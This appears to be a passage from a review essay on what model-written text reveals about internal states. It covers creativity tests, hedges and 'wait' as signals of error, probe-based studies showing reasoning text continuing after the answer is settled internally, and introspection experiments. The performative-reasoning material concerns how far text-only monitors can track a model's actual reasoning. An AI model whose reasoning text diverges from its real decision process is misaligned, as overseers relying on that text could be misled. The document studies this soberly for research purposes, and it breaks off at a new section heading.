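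If three words have pairwise similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the score is 80. The formula rewards unrelated words but doesn't measure whether a writer has found a relation between them, so a random pair of nouns can score as high as a pair linked by an insightful analogy.

In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) examined whether scores on these tests predict how models perform on creative tasks. They gave 55 models several tests and compared the results with existing benchmarks. The Divergent Association Task was the best predictor of creative writing, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.76 on three benchmarks. After the researchers removed the part of the benchmark scores explained by general ability, the correlations were still between 0.39 and 0.68.

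The tests were worse at predicting other kinds of creativity. None significantly predicted how varied a model's answers were when it received the same open-ended prompt repeatedly. The benchmark that comes closest to measuring links between domains has models produce analogies and blends between unrelated things. Its best predictor was a test in which models write chains of associated words, but the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.22, which was not significant, after controlling for general ability.

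Individual answers also give reason for doubt. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the Divergent Association Task but included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40 of its lists. Across five models, the training that turns a base model into an assistant raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words in 40 lists from 296 to 97. A simple program that built its list from the word distances scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models.

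Schapiro and colleagues suggest three explanations for a model's high score. It may have memorized a list of distant words, it may carry out something like the simple program internally, or it may have a general ability to make remote associations. The correlation with creative writing gives some support to the last explanation, but it compares whole models, so it can't show which process produced a particular list. The 39 appearances of "quasar" look more like the result of a memorized word or a fixed procedure than of a new search each time.

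If models reached original ideas mainly by connecting distant subjects, asking them to do so should make their ideas more original. Liu, Dubova and colleagues tested this with 140 people and seven models in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026). In some prompts, they asked for a new product feature inspired by a random source, such as a backpack feature inspired by a cactus. In others, they asked for a feature that would meet a user need. Another group of people then rated the ideas for originality from 1 to 5.

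The random sources raised the average rating of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. The models' ideas were more original than people's under both kinds of prompt, but on average the sources did not raise their ratings. Ratings for the two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, did rise by 0.12 for the more distant half of the pairings and by 0.24 for the most distant tenth. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may respond differently.

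One explanation the researchers offer is that models already make fairly remote associations without help, so only a very remote source adds anything. If so, a model's original idea may have come from a distant domain even when nobody asked for one and the text doesn't mention it. The source can easily disappear from the text. To make the ideas comparable for rating, the researchers had o3 rewrite them all as short product descriptions without the analogy. A reader of one description, for a backpack that collects moisture from the air, couldn't tell that the idea came from a cactus.

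People and models also borrowed different features. Asked for a car inspired by a pickle, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model suggested capsules of brine that would seal scratches. One of the researchers scored all 1,400 such ideas and found that models mostly transferred structure or function and people mostly transferred appearance, though others need to check these judgments. When the researchers told several models to answer as an artist attentive to appearance, those models also proposed pickle-green cars. The kind of link in the text therefore depends partly on the prompt, which weakens the evidence that the models were mapping relations.

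Liu, Dubova and colleagues point out that they saw only the finished ideas, not any that a person or model considered and rejected, so their results can't identify the process that produced the ideas. A remote association can't identify it either, because a memorized list, a fixed procedure and real mapping between domains can all produce one.

Readers can learn more by extending an analogy than by measuring how far apart its two domains are. If a model has compared a reservoir with a savings account, a reader could ask it what corresponds to rain. If it answers "a deposit", it can probably map one domain onto the other. But the comparison is already in the text by then, so the answer doesn't show that the model had made this connection when it wrote the sentence.

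## Hedges and self-corrections in reasoning text

Readers tend to treat hedges and self-corrections as more direct evidence of a model's internal processing than its choice of subject or vocabulary, because phrases such as "maybe" and "wait, that's wrong" appear to describe the model's own thinking.

A hedge such as "maybe" might mean that the answer is probably wrong, or that the model is unsure of it. These are different claims, because a model can be unsure of a correct answer. Researchers need an answer key to test whether hedges mark errors, and an internal variable, such as a probe's confidence in the answer, to test whether they mark uncertainty.

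### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared reasoning text with activations in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used multiple-choice questions with four options. The easier questions came from MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

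- An attention probe read the activations of all the tokens so far. It had learned during training which tokens to weight most heavily.
- To force an answer, the researchers cut the reasoning off, added text that ended it and began the answer, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D.
- A text-only monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the reasoning so far. It named the answer that the text pointed to, or "N/A" if the text didn't yet point to one.

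The attention probe correctly predicted R1's final MMLU answer 88 percent of the time, averaged over positions in the text. A simpler probe that read one token at a time scored 32 percent, barely above guessing, so most single tokens don't reveal the answer.

The researchers call reasoning performative when the model's activations already show a settled answer but the model keeps deliberating in its text. In one example, R1 was given a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was above 90 percent before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

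To measure this, Boppana and colleagues calculated how quickly each method's accuracy rose as the text went on. The performativity rate is the average difference between two slopes:

rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the monitor's accuracy climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over a response, while the probe's climbs from 0.5 to 0.9. The slopes are 0.8 and 0.4, and the rate is 0.4. The researchers also calculated the rate using forced answers instead of the probe.

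| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's reasoning was therefore much more performative on the easier questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the hard questions was more than half its rate on the easy ones. A rate near zero means only that the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rose at the same pace, so the rate would be zero even if the probe's accuracy stayed 0.3 above the monitor's throughout.

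Stopping the reasoning early gives further evidence that much of the text on easy questions doesn't affect the answer. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97 percent of the original MMLU accuracy with 68 percent fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80 percent confidence also kept 97 percent of the original accuracy, with half the tokens.

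"Theater" suggests an intention to mislead, which these experiments don't show. The models were prompted to analyse each question step by step, and a student who knows the answer but has to show their working would write similar text. The monitor was also instructed to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early, which widens the gap at the start.

The difference between easy and hard questions fits the argument from serial depth, which implies that written steps matter most when a problem is hard for the model. Results from smaller models trained on R1's outputs also fit this argument. On MMLU, the smaller models' answers generally became readable later than R1's, and the monitor trailed the probe by less in the first half of the reasoning.

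### Inflection points and confidence

A model that is confident throughout could still write "wait" out of habit. To see how often this happens, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label three kinds of inflection point in R1's MMLU responses: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They counted 215 of 522 responses as consistently confident, meaning that the probe's confidence never fell below 90 percent.

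The consistently confident responses had 0.020 inflection points per step, where a step is a paragraph of reasoning, and the others had 0.045. Most inflection points in both groups were reconsiderations.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. A twofold difference in rate is too small to support "almost exclusively." The comparison group also contains every response in which the probe's confidence was ever below 90 percent, including any in which it stayed low throughout and never shifted.

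Bayes' rule shows how much a single inflection point should change a reader's mind. Before reading, the chance that a response is not consistently confident is 307 out of 522, or about 59 percent. The calculation is then:

- prior odds: 307 / 215 ≈ 1.43
- likelihood ratio: 0.045 / 0.020 = 2.25
- posterior odds: 1.43 × 2.25 ≈ 3.21, or about 76 percent

This is a simplification, because responses differ in their number of steps. It assumes the reader picks a random response and then a random step from it. A reader who picks a random step from the whole collection is more likely to get one from a long response.

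The published figures allow a rough correction. Across all responses, R1's rate was 0.038 inflection points per step. The two groups' rates average to this only if about 28 percent of the steps came from consistently confident responses. Those made up 41 percent of all responses, so the others must have been nearly twice as long on average. A random step therefore has about a 72 percent chance of coming from one of the other responses, and a step with an inflection point has about an 85 percent chance. About one inflection point in seven still occurs in a response where the probe was confident from start to finish.

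GPT-OSS showed the same pattern with a smaller ratio. Its rates of inflection points on MMLU were 0.053 in consistently confident responses and 0.096 in the others. Even the lower rate was higher than R1's rate in responses that were not consistently confident, so a reader who judged GPT-OSS by R1's rates would mistake its confident responses for uncertain ones.

Question difficulty may explain part of the difference within each model. A hard question can both lower the probe's confidence and lead the model to write more reconsiderations, even if the model doesn't reconsider when its confidence changes. Comparing several responses to the same question would help separate the two effects.

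### Do doubts coincide with changes in confidence?

In some responses, the text and the activations clearly change together. In one, R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code, and the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent. At step 38, R1 wrote about how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to a new answer.

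Boppana and colleagues then checked whether such cases were typical. They looked for steps where the probability of the probe's top answer changed by at least 20 percent, and counted inflection points within the next 10 steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as in stretches without one. On GPQA-Diamond they found no such relationship. Inflection points predicted later shifts in R1's confidence poorly or not at all on both sets of questions.

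The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret because the paper describes them inconsistently. According to the main text, inflection points tended to come before shifts in confidence on both sets of questions. According to the appendix, reconsiderations on MMLU followed 59 percent of shifts but appeared in only 35 percent of stretches without a shift, and the pattern reversed on GPQA-Diamond.

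Changing the window length or shift size also altered the results substantially, and the researchers concluded there was no consistent local relationship. An inflection point is therefore better evidence of uncertainty somewhere in the response than of a change in the model's belief at that sentence.

### What leads a model to write "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the activations just before the word "wait". They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's reasoning, together with the base model it came from. They trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that analyses both models' activations at once, to find features that were shared by the two models or unique to one.

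They then estimated how much each of 32,768 features contributed to the probability of "wait" at the next token:

contribution of feature j = P(wait) − P(wait with feature j set to zero)

Researchers kept the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. The features that promoted "wait" were mostly active in passages where the model backtracked. Strengthening them often produced nothing but "wait wait wait", and reversing them removed the word. These features may therefore control the word itself more than any kind of reasoning.

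The features that suppressed "wait" had more varied effects. The researchers steered the model with them while it looked for three primes that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its first approach, repeated "I don't know", or brought up unrelated knowledge. The absence of "wait" therefore doesn't show that the model is proceeding confidently.

These descriptions come mostly from that one prompt. In a broader test on 100 mathematics problems, the researchers strengthened four features for the first 100 tokens. Accuracy stayed close to the original 81 percent for the three suppressing features but fell to 61 percent for the promoting one. Responses became longer in all four cases, so extra deliberation did not clearly improve accuracy.

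The same word can also appear at different stages of solving a problem. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at many points, asked for the answer, and tracked the probability of the correct one. In successful responses, that probability usually jumped. They called a "wait" before the jump a "rethink", which extends or revises the reasoning, and a "wait" after it a "recall", which checks an answer the model has already reached.

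The researchers needed the correct answer and the model's probabilities to tell the two apart. A reader has only the surrounding words, which don't help much. The researchers' examples include "Wait, but actually" from before the jump and "Wait, but let me think again" from after it.

Hwang and colleagues also compared two 32-billion-parameter models that share a base model and learned from R1's reasoning. R1-32B trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B on about 1,000. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about one and a half times as often as R1-32B. But a "wait" from R1-32B was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percent in the probability of the correct answer.

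This suggests that a model needs far fewer examples to learn to write "wait" than to learn when reconsidering will help. The researchers then stopped the models from using words associated with wrong answers, such as "wait" and "alternatively". R1-32B's average accuracy fell from 81.0 to 77.3 percent, while s1.1-32B's rose from 70.2 to 71.2 percent. The words evidently contribute to R1-32B's reasoning, although they are more common when its answer is wrong.

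### Doubt without a visible error

Some self-corrections respond to a contradiction or failed check in the text, while others question a step with no visible error. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, call the first kind reactive and the second proactive. They had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning was on a wrong path when each proactive correction occurred. Across four reasoning models, GPT-5 judged it wrong in an average of only 24.4 percent of cases, with a range from 15.8 to 37.3 percent.

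Kim and colleagues don't report how often the reasoning was wrong at comparable points where the model expressed no doubt, so this result doesn't establish that proactive doubt is a poor sign of error. If the reasoning was wrong at 10 percent of those points, doubt would still be useful evidence of an error. The result also doesn't show whether the doubt matched the model's internal state, since a model can be unsure of a step that happens to be right.

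Their next experiment shows that expressions of doubt can change the reasoning that follows. They took failed solutions by two models that rarely correct themselves, cut them off at various points, and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The models then reached the right answer about 15 percent of the time. When the researchers cut the solutions off 90 percent of the way through and inserted nothing, the models almost never recovered.

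The inserted "wait" led to corrections even though nothing inside the model had produced it. The word can therefore trigger a check as well as reflect one, and a model that has learned to write it regularly may benefit even when it hasn't detected an error. Every solution in the experiment was already wrong, so the 15 percent figure doesn't show how often the same phrase would make the model change a right answer to a wrong one.

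Kim and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that uncertainty is "informationally inert" until the model puts it into words. This claim is too strong, because later steps can also use earlier activations. But written doubt has the advantage of passing through all the layers again, and it makes a check more likely to follow.

### Hedges as a sign of error

If a reader wants to know only whether an answer is right, wording can be quite informative. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted hedges such as "maybe" and checking words such as "verify" in the reasoning of seven models. Their score is the hedge-to-verify ratio, where h is the number of hedges and v the number of checking words:

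HVR = h / (v + 1)

A response with six hedges and two checking words scores 2. The score drops to 1 if there are five checking words, because the model seems to have checked more of the claims it hedged.

Across three sets of multiple-choice questions, the ratio alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75. This was about as good as asking the models for their confidence (0.75) and better than using the length of the reasoning (0.70). Combining the ratio with stated confidence gave 0.79.

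The clearest result was that 96.1 percent of the responses with no hedges were correct. These made up about a quarter of the 5,455 responses. Overall accuracy was about 80 percent, so responses with at least one hedge were still correct about 75 percent of the time. The absence of hedges is therefore much stronger evidence that a response is correct than their presence is that it is wrong.

The inflection rates that Boppana and colleagues measured in R1 would produce the same asymmetry. If every response had 50 steps and inflection points occurred independently, about 36 percent of the consistently confident responses would contain no inflection points, compared with 10 percent of the others. Finding at least one would raise the chance that a response was not consistently confident only from 59 to 67 percent, but finding none would lower it to 28 percent.

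The share of responses with no hedges varies widely between models. It was 53 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but under 1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where only four of the seven hedge-free responses were correct. For these two models and Grok 4.1 Fast, Pandey and colleagues had only the companies' summaries of the reasoning. Summarizing can add or remove hedges, so these counts may partly reflect the summaries rather than the original reasoning.

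The pattern seems to extend to words about thinking. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label teachers' remarks in classroom transcripts, for example as "pressing for reasoning", and briefly explain each label. They compared the labels with human experts' labels. Explanations of wrong labels were five times as likely to rely on tentative words such as "might", and twice as likely to use insight words such as "think" and "realize". Explanations of correct labels contained more causal words, such as "because".

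The researchers' examples suggest that models use the insight words simply to describe people in a classroom. One wrong explanation refers to a teacher who prompts students to write about "their thinking", and another to a teacher who is "checking understanding". The researchers instead interpret the words as "performative" reflection, in which a model describes its own thinking because it has no clear argument. A word count can't distinguish these two uses, so the result doesn't show that a model is more likely to be wrong when it reflects on its own thinking.

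The short explanations also differ from a chain of thought, because the models wrote them to justify a label. Their wording can still help predict errors. A classifier that used only the words of the explanations correctly identified 81 percent of the labels as right or wrong. Some of the useful words were specific to the task, such as "verbatim" for the label "restating".

### Hedges in final answers

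Many users see only the final answer, where hedges appear to be much less useful. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and in one that left out essential information. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They turned reasoning off or used its lowest setting, and asked for accurate and concise answers.

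The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. A hedge therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 in favour of an error, almost the same as the ratio for R1's inflection points. Yet the AUROC was only 0.56, close to guessing. For a signal that is either present or absent, the two figures are connected:

AUROC = 1/2 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) / 2

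This gives 0.57, close to the 0.56 that the researchers calculated from a three-level scale. A hedge is moderately informative when it occurs, but three quarters of the wrong answers had none.

Removing essential information from the questions raised the error rate from 39 to 52 percent of attempted answers. The models had to guess, for example, who "this chief" was, but their wrong answers to incomplete questions did not contain significantly more hedges than their wrong answers to clear ones (27.3 against 22.3 percent). In about a third of cases, they asked for the missing information or declined to answer. In the rest, they usually answered as if the question were complete.

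Even identifying a hedge can be hard. Two raters at first agreed only moderately on how uncertain the answers sounded, with a kappa of 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers.

### Hedges and the model's own confidence

A model might use hedges in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90 percent sure, people would misread the word, but it would still be a consistent signal. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for such consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling K more responses to the same question and counting how many contradicted it:

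confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting responses) / K

The average confidence of the sentences containing each hedge predicted the confidence of new sentences fairly well within the same task, with errors between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different task, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, so a hedge that accompanies high confidence in one task can accompany lower confidence in another.

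The difference between hedging and not hedging stays fairly stable across tasks, but a reader can learn little from whether a model writes "perhaps" or "probably". Most models ranked the hedges similarly across tasks, but the rankings included "no hedge" as an option. When the researchers removed it, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B.

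Liu and Cohan measure a model's confidence by how consistently it gives the same answer over repeated samples, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as confident. This is closer to measuring the model's internal state than scoring its answers against a key would be, but it is still a measure of behaviour, and they did not examine the model's activations. Their prompt also told models to hedge when uncertain, so the results may differ for hedges that models write without instruction.

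### Word lists and signals from inside the model

A fixed list of words is easy to use but fits some models better than others. Kim and colleagues proposed nine words as signs of doubt, based on the reasoning of four models. "Wait" appeared in 73 percent of the expressions of doubt they examined, and "alternatively" in 1.2 percent. But Hwang and colleagues found that "alternatively" was the strongest sign of a wrong answer in another model, QwQ-32B. Its average probability after a paragraph break was 17.8 percent in unsuccessful reasoning and 7.8 percent in successful reasoning.

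Even a word as common as "the" can be associated with success in one model and failure in another with the same base. After a paragraph break, "the" was more probable in R1-32B's reasoning when it succeeded, but more probable in QwQ-32B's when it failed. The words associated with errors were much the same in versions of R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A model's training therefore seems to affect these associations more than its size does.

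Pandey and colleagues handled these differences by building a separate list for each model. They started with general words such as "maybe" and "check", then used 90 sample responses to find phrases that the model used in similar ways. For Claude on one set of questions, the ratio's AUROC was 0.83 with the model's own list and 0.70 with the general words. Using separate lists reduces the effect of each model's usual wording, but the method could still fail on a model that learned to stop hedging.

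A researcher with access to the model can look for turning points without choosing any words. *PivotTrace*, the method introduced in *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026), uses attention. For each token t, it averages the attention that t receives from tokens between 20 and 100 positions later:

αₜ = (1 / |W|) Σₛ Aₛₜ

Here W is the set of later tokens, and Aₛₜ is the share of token s's attention that goes to token t. The method does this for the attention components that attend furthest back and counts the peaks. The idea is that later text keeps referring back to the points where the model switches from one line of reasoning to another.

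Responses with more peaks were less likely to be correct, and the number of peaks identified hard questions better than average next-token uncertainty did. When the researchers used this number to choose which training questions needed human answers, a small model trained with answers to 29.3 percent of the questions slightly outperformed one trained with answers to all of them.

These results don't establish that attention is better than counting "wait", because the main experiments don't compare it with a word list. Response length may also explain part of the success. A peak has to rank among the top 5 percent of attention scores, so a longer response has more tokens that could qualify, and longer responses are more likely to be wrong.

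Another approach tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token over the whole response. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this uncertainty with a few numbers, including its slope and its averages near the beginning, middle and end. In five small models, uncertainty fell more steeply in responses that led to correct answers. These numbers predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.81 on school mathematics, and the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80. But on a set of logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across models.

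Internal measurements therefore don't always predict errors better than wording does. Pandey and colleagues reached 0.75 with word counts alone, though they used different models and questions. A model's uncertainty about the next token can also come from a choice between two equally good phrasings rather than from doubt about the answer.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they examine different kinds of text. A chain of thought may run to thousands of words, with many chances to hedge, so an absence of hedges is notable. A one-sentence answer often contains no hedges, whether it is right or wrong. The task also matters, because an error in a calculation can lead to a contradiction that the model detects, while the model may be unable to distinguish a falsely recalled fact from a true one.

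They also test different claims. The likelihood ratios below follow from the published figures, and the last is approximate because it depends on a rounded estimate of overall accuracy.

| Text feature | Evidence that | Likelihood ratio | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection point, R1 | The response is not consistently confident | 2.3 | Boppana and colleagues |
| Inflection point, GPT-OSS | The response is not consistently confident | 1.8 | Boppana and colleagues |
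| "Wait" after a paragraph break, R1-32B | The answer is wrong | 1.7 | Hwang and colleagues |
| Hedge in a final answer, five models | The answer is wrong | 2.2 | Sadi and colleagues |
| No hedge in the reasoning, seven models | The answer is right | 6 | Pandey and colleagues |

The first two ratios concern the model's state and don't measure whether its answers were right. The other three concern whether the answers were right, but none of those studies used a probe to check whether the model was unsure. A high ratio for errors could arise without any internal signal of doubt, for instance if a model had learned to hedge on the kinds of questions that people find difficult. Hedges could also match a model's confidence perfectly without revealing errors, if the model were as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

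A reader also can't multiply these ratios each time a word recurs, because one hard question or one habit from training can produce every occurrence. Ten independent occurrences of "wait" at 1.7 each would multiply the odds of a wrong answer by about 200, but when all ten share a cause, the tenth adds much less evidence than the first.

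## Words models use for their own internal states

Hedges usually concern an answer, but phrases such as "I notice" and "I feel drawn" are worded as descriptions of the model itself. Researchers have tested these phrases by measuring internal variables the phrases might describe and by changing the model's internal state to see whether its words change too.

### "Loop" and "mirror"

The most direct test of introspective vocabulary is in *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026). Dadfar asked models to write 1,000 numbered observations, called "pulls", about what happens when they process the question "what are you?" Dadfar told them to invent words for whatever they found, but suggested none. Each run produced about 3,000 to 30,000 tokens.

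Llama 3.1 70B wrote words such as "loop" and "surge", and Qwen 2.5 32B wrote words such as "mirror" and "expand". Dadfar counted related words together, so the "loop" count includes "recursive" and "circular", and the "mirror" count includes "reflect" and "reflection".

Dadfar also recorded the activations at one early layer and reduced each token's vector to its norm, or length. Several statistics then summarised how the norm changed over a run. One was lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each token's norm and the previous token's:

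autocorrelation = corr(‖hₜ‖, ‖hₜ₋₁‖)

Lag-1 autocorrelation is high when the norm changes slowly. It is 0.67 for the norms 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and −1 for 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5. Another statistic, low-frequency spectral power, measures slow rises and falls in the norm.

When Llama used more "loop" words in a run, autocorrelation was higher, and when Qwen used more "mirror" words, slow oscillation was stronger. As a control, Dadfar had the models describe outside subjects that call for the same words, such as roller coasters for "loop" and lakes for "mirror". Llama used "loop" words about nine times as often in these descriptions, but the correlation almost disappeared. The z and p values in the table were calculated from the published correlations, not by Dadfar.

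| Words and model | Statistic | Self-examination (50 runs) | Description (25 runs) | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Loop", Llama | Autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| "Surge", Llama | Highest norm | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.9 | 0.39 |
| "Mirror", Qwen | Slow oscillation | 0.62 | −0.09 | 3.2 | 0.002 |
| "Expand", Qwen | Slow oscillation | 0.58 | −0.14 | 3.1 | 0.002 |
| "Resonance", Qwen | Highest norm | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.7 | 0.09 |

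Dadfar concludes that every link except the one for "surge" is specific to self-examination, because the correlation is significant there and not in the descriptions. But two correlations can fall on either side of the threshold for significance without differing significantly from each other. Fisher's test compares them directly:

z = [artanh(r₁) − artanh(r₂)] / √[1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)]

For "loop", this gives (0.472 − 0.050) / 0.258 ≈ 1.6, a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten. For "mirror", it gives (0.725 + 0.090) / 0.258 ≈ 3.2, which chance would rarely produce. The "loop" control was also too small, since with 25 runs it would miss a true correlation of 0.44 about 40 percent of the time.

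### Other explanations for the correlations

Dadfar correlated the activation statistics with the total number of introspective words in each run, without adjusting for the run's length. A run of 30,000 tokens has room for ten times as many "loop" words as one of 3,000. If longer runs also have higher autocorrelation, the number of "loop" words will correlate with autocorrelation even if those words don't describe anything in the model's processing.

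Dadfar replies that introspection causes the length, because a model that examines itself more deeply writes more. This could be true, but it doesn't show that the word "loop" is informative, since any word that becomes more common in longer texts would show the same correlation. Dadfar also notes that the descriptions were longer and contained more "loop" words, yet showed no correlation. But if the descriptions varied little in length from run to run, length could not have produced a correlation among them.

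The better reply is a check on ten control words, including "the" and "system". Nine had correlations with autocorrelation below 0.32. The tenth, "pull", which is the prompt's name for an observation, reached 0.40. Dadfar dismisses this result on the grounds that the word tracks the output by design. But if a word from the instructions correlates almost as strongly as "loop", the statistic may reflect how regularly the model kept to the list format.

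Repetition could cause both the words and the statistic without the model observing its activations. If a run keeps repeating lines such as "the recursive loop deepens", it will accumulate "loop" words, and the repeated phrasing will also give the activations a regular pattern.

The objection about length applies less to the "mirror" result. When Dadfar divided the oscillation measure by the number of tokens, the correlation barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.60, while the correlations for all the control words fell below 0.13. The "mirror" result also depended less on extreme runs than the other two Qwen results. Without outliers, the correlation fell to 0.54 for "mirror", 0.38 for "expand" and 0.30 for "resonance". Repetition could still be the cause, because "reflect" is an ordinary verb for a model to repeat when asked to examine itself.

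All these correlations are also between runs, so they show that runs with more "loop" words tend to have higher autocorrelation overall, but not that autocorrelation rises when the model writes "loop". Dadfar leaves testing this to future work. A simpler check would be to have Llama read self-examinations written by another model. If the same correlation appeared, it would come from the text and not from Llama observing itself.

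Even if the correlation is real, the words might not be accurate descriptions. Of the two short sequences of norms, the one that keeps repeating has the lowest possible autocorrelation and the one that rises once and stays there has a high one, so "loop" is a poor name for what the statistic measures. It is even less clear why "mirror" should mean a slow oscillation. The significant words also differed between the two models, so a reader couldn't use a dictionary built for Llama to interpret Qwen.

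### Prompt wording and introspective vocabulary

Dadfar also used a deflationary prompt to tell the model that it was statistical pattern-matching with no interiority. To compare this with an internal intervention, Dadfar built a steering vector from the difference between Llama's activations for the word "glint" when it was describing its own processing and when it was describing light on a lake. The table shows the average number of introspective words per 1,000 characters in Llama 70B's output.

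| Prompt | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 13.84 | 16.59 |
| Deflationary | 10.50 | 13.55 |

The prompt had a larger effect than steering. The difference between the two prompts was 1.17 standard deviations, about twice the average effect of steering (0.59). The raw differences were closer, at 3.3 words for the prompt and about 2.9 for steering. Steering under the deflationary prompt almost restored the neutral level.

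Dadfar suggests that a "permission gate" controls how much introspective content gets through, depending on the prompt. A simpler explanation is that models adopt the vocabulary of their instructions. The deflationary prompt uses mechanical language, and a model that continues in that style will use words like "shimmer" less often. Either explanation could be true even if the introspective words are inaccurate.

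The effect was even clearer in tests of Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1, where Dadfar asked for one final word to sum up the experience. Under the neutral prompt, all 34 final words were experiential, such as "wondering". Under the deflationary prompt, 91 percent of the 37 words were mechanical, such as "process". The final word therefore reveals a lot about the prompt.

In 70 pairs of steered and unsteered runs, Dadfar also found that the more steering increased the variability of Llama's norms, the more it tended to increase the number of "shimmer" words (r = 0.36). Dadfar argues that this establishes a causal link between the two. But steering could have affected the norms and the vocabulary separately, especially as Dadfar added the vector and measured the norms at the same layer.

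### Planting a concept and asking about it

In concept injection, researchers change a model's activations while keeping the text the same. This avoids the circularity of comparing text with activations computed from it. Lindsey (2025) used the method on several Anthropic models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

Lindsey made a vector for "all caps", for example, by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In one trial with the "all caps" vector, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed an injected thought, which seemed related to loudness or shouting.

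With the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the models Anthropic had released never claimed to detect one. Their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, so a correct report is at least about 7 times as likely with an injection as without one (0.20 / 0.03). The absence of a correct report is only weak evidence against an injection, because the models failed on about 80 percent of injections.

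Lindsey sets four conditions for calling such a report introspective:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
- The causal path stays inside the model, so the model can't work out the state by reading what it has already written.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state, and doesn't merely feel a pull towards saying the word.

Claude often reported an injection before it had written anything related to the concept, which supports the third condition. Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth directly, but the yes-or-no question gives indirect evidence for it, because injecting a concept such as "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" but not obviously more likely to say "yes".

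Another experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier activations even when it isn't asked to introspect. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's previous answer and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before that answer, Claude was more likely to say it had meant to write the word. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the difference had to come from the activations.

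These results support only a small part of what Claude wrote. Lindsey notes that the experiment can confirm that Claude detected a concept and named it correctly, but that details such as the thought feeling "overly intense" may be invented. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained not to refuse requests did better. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

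### Noticing a change and naming it

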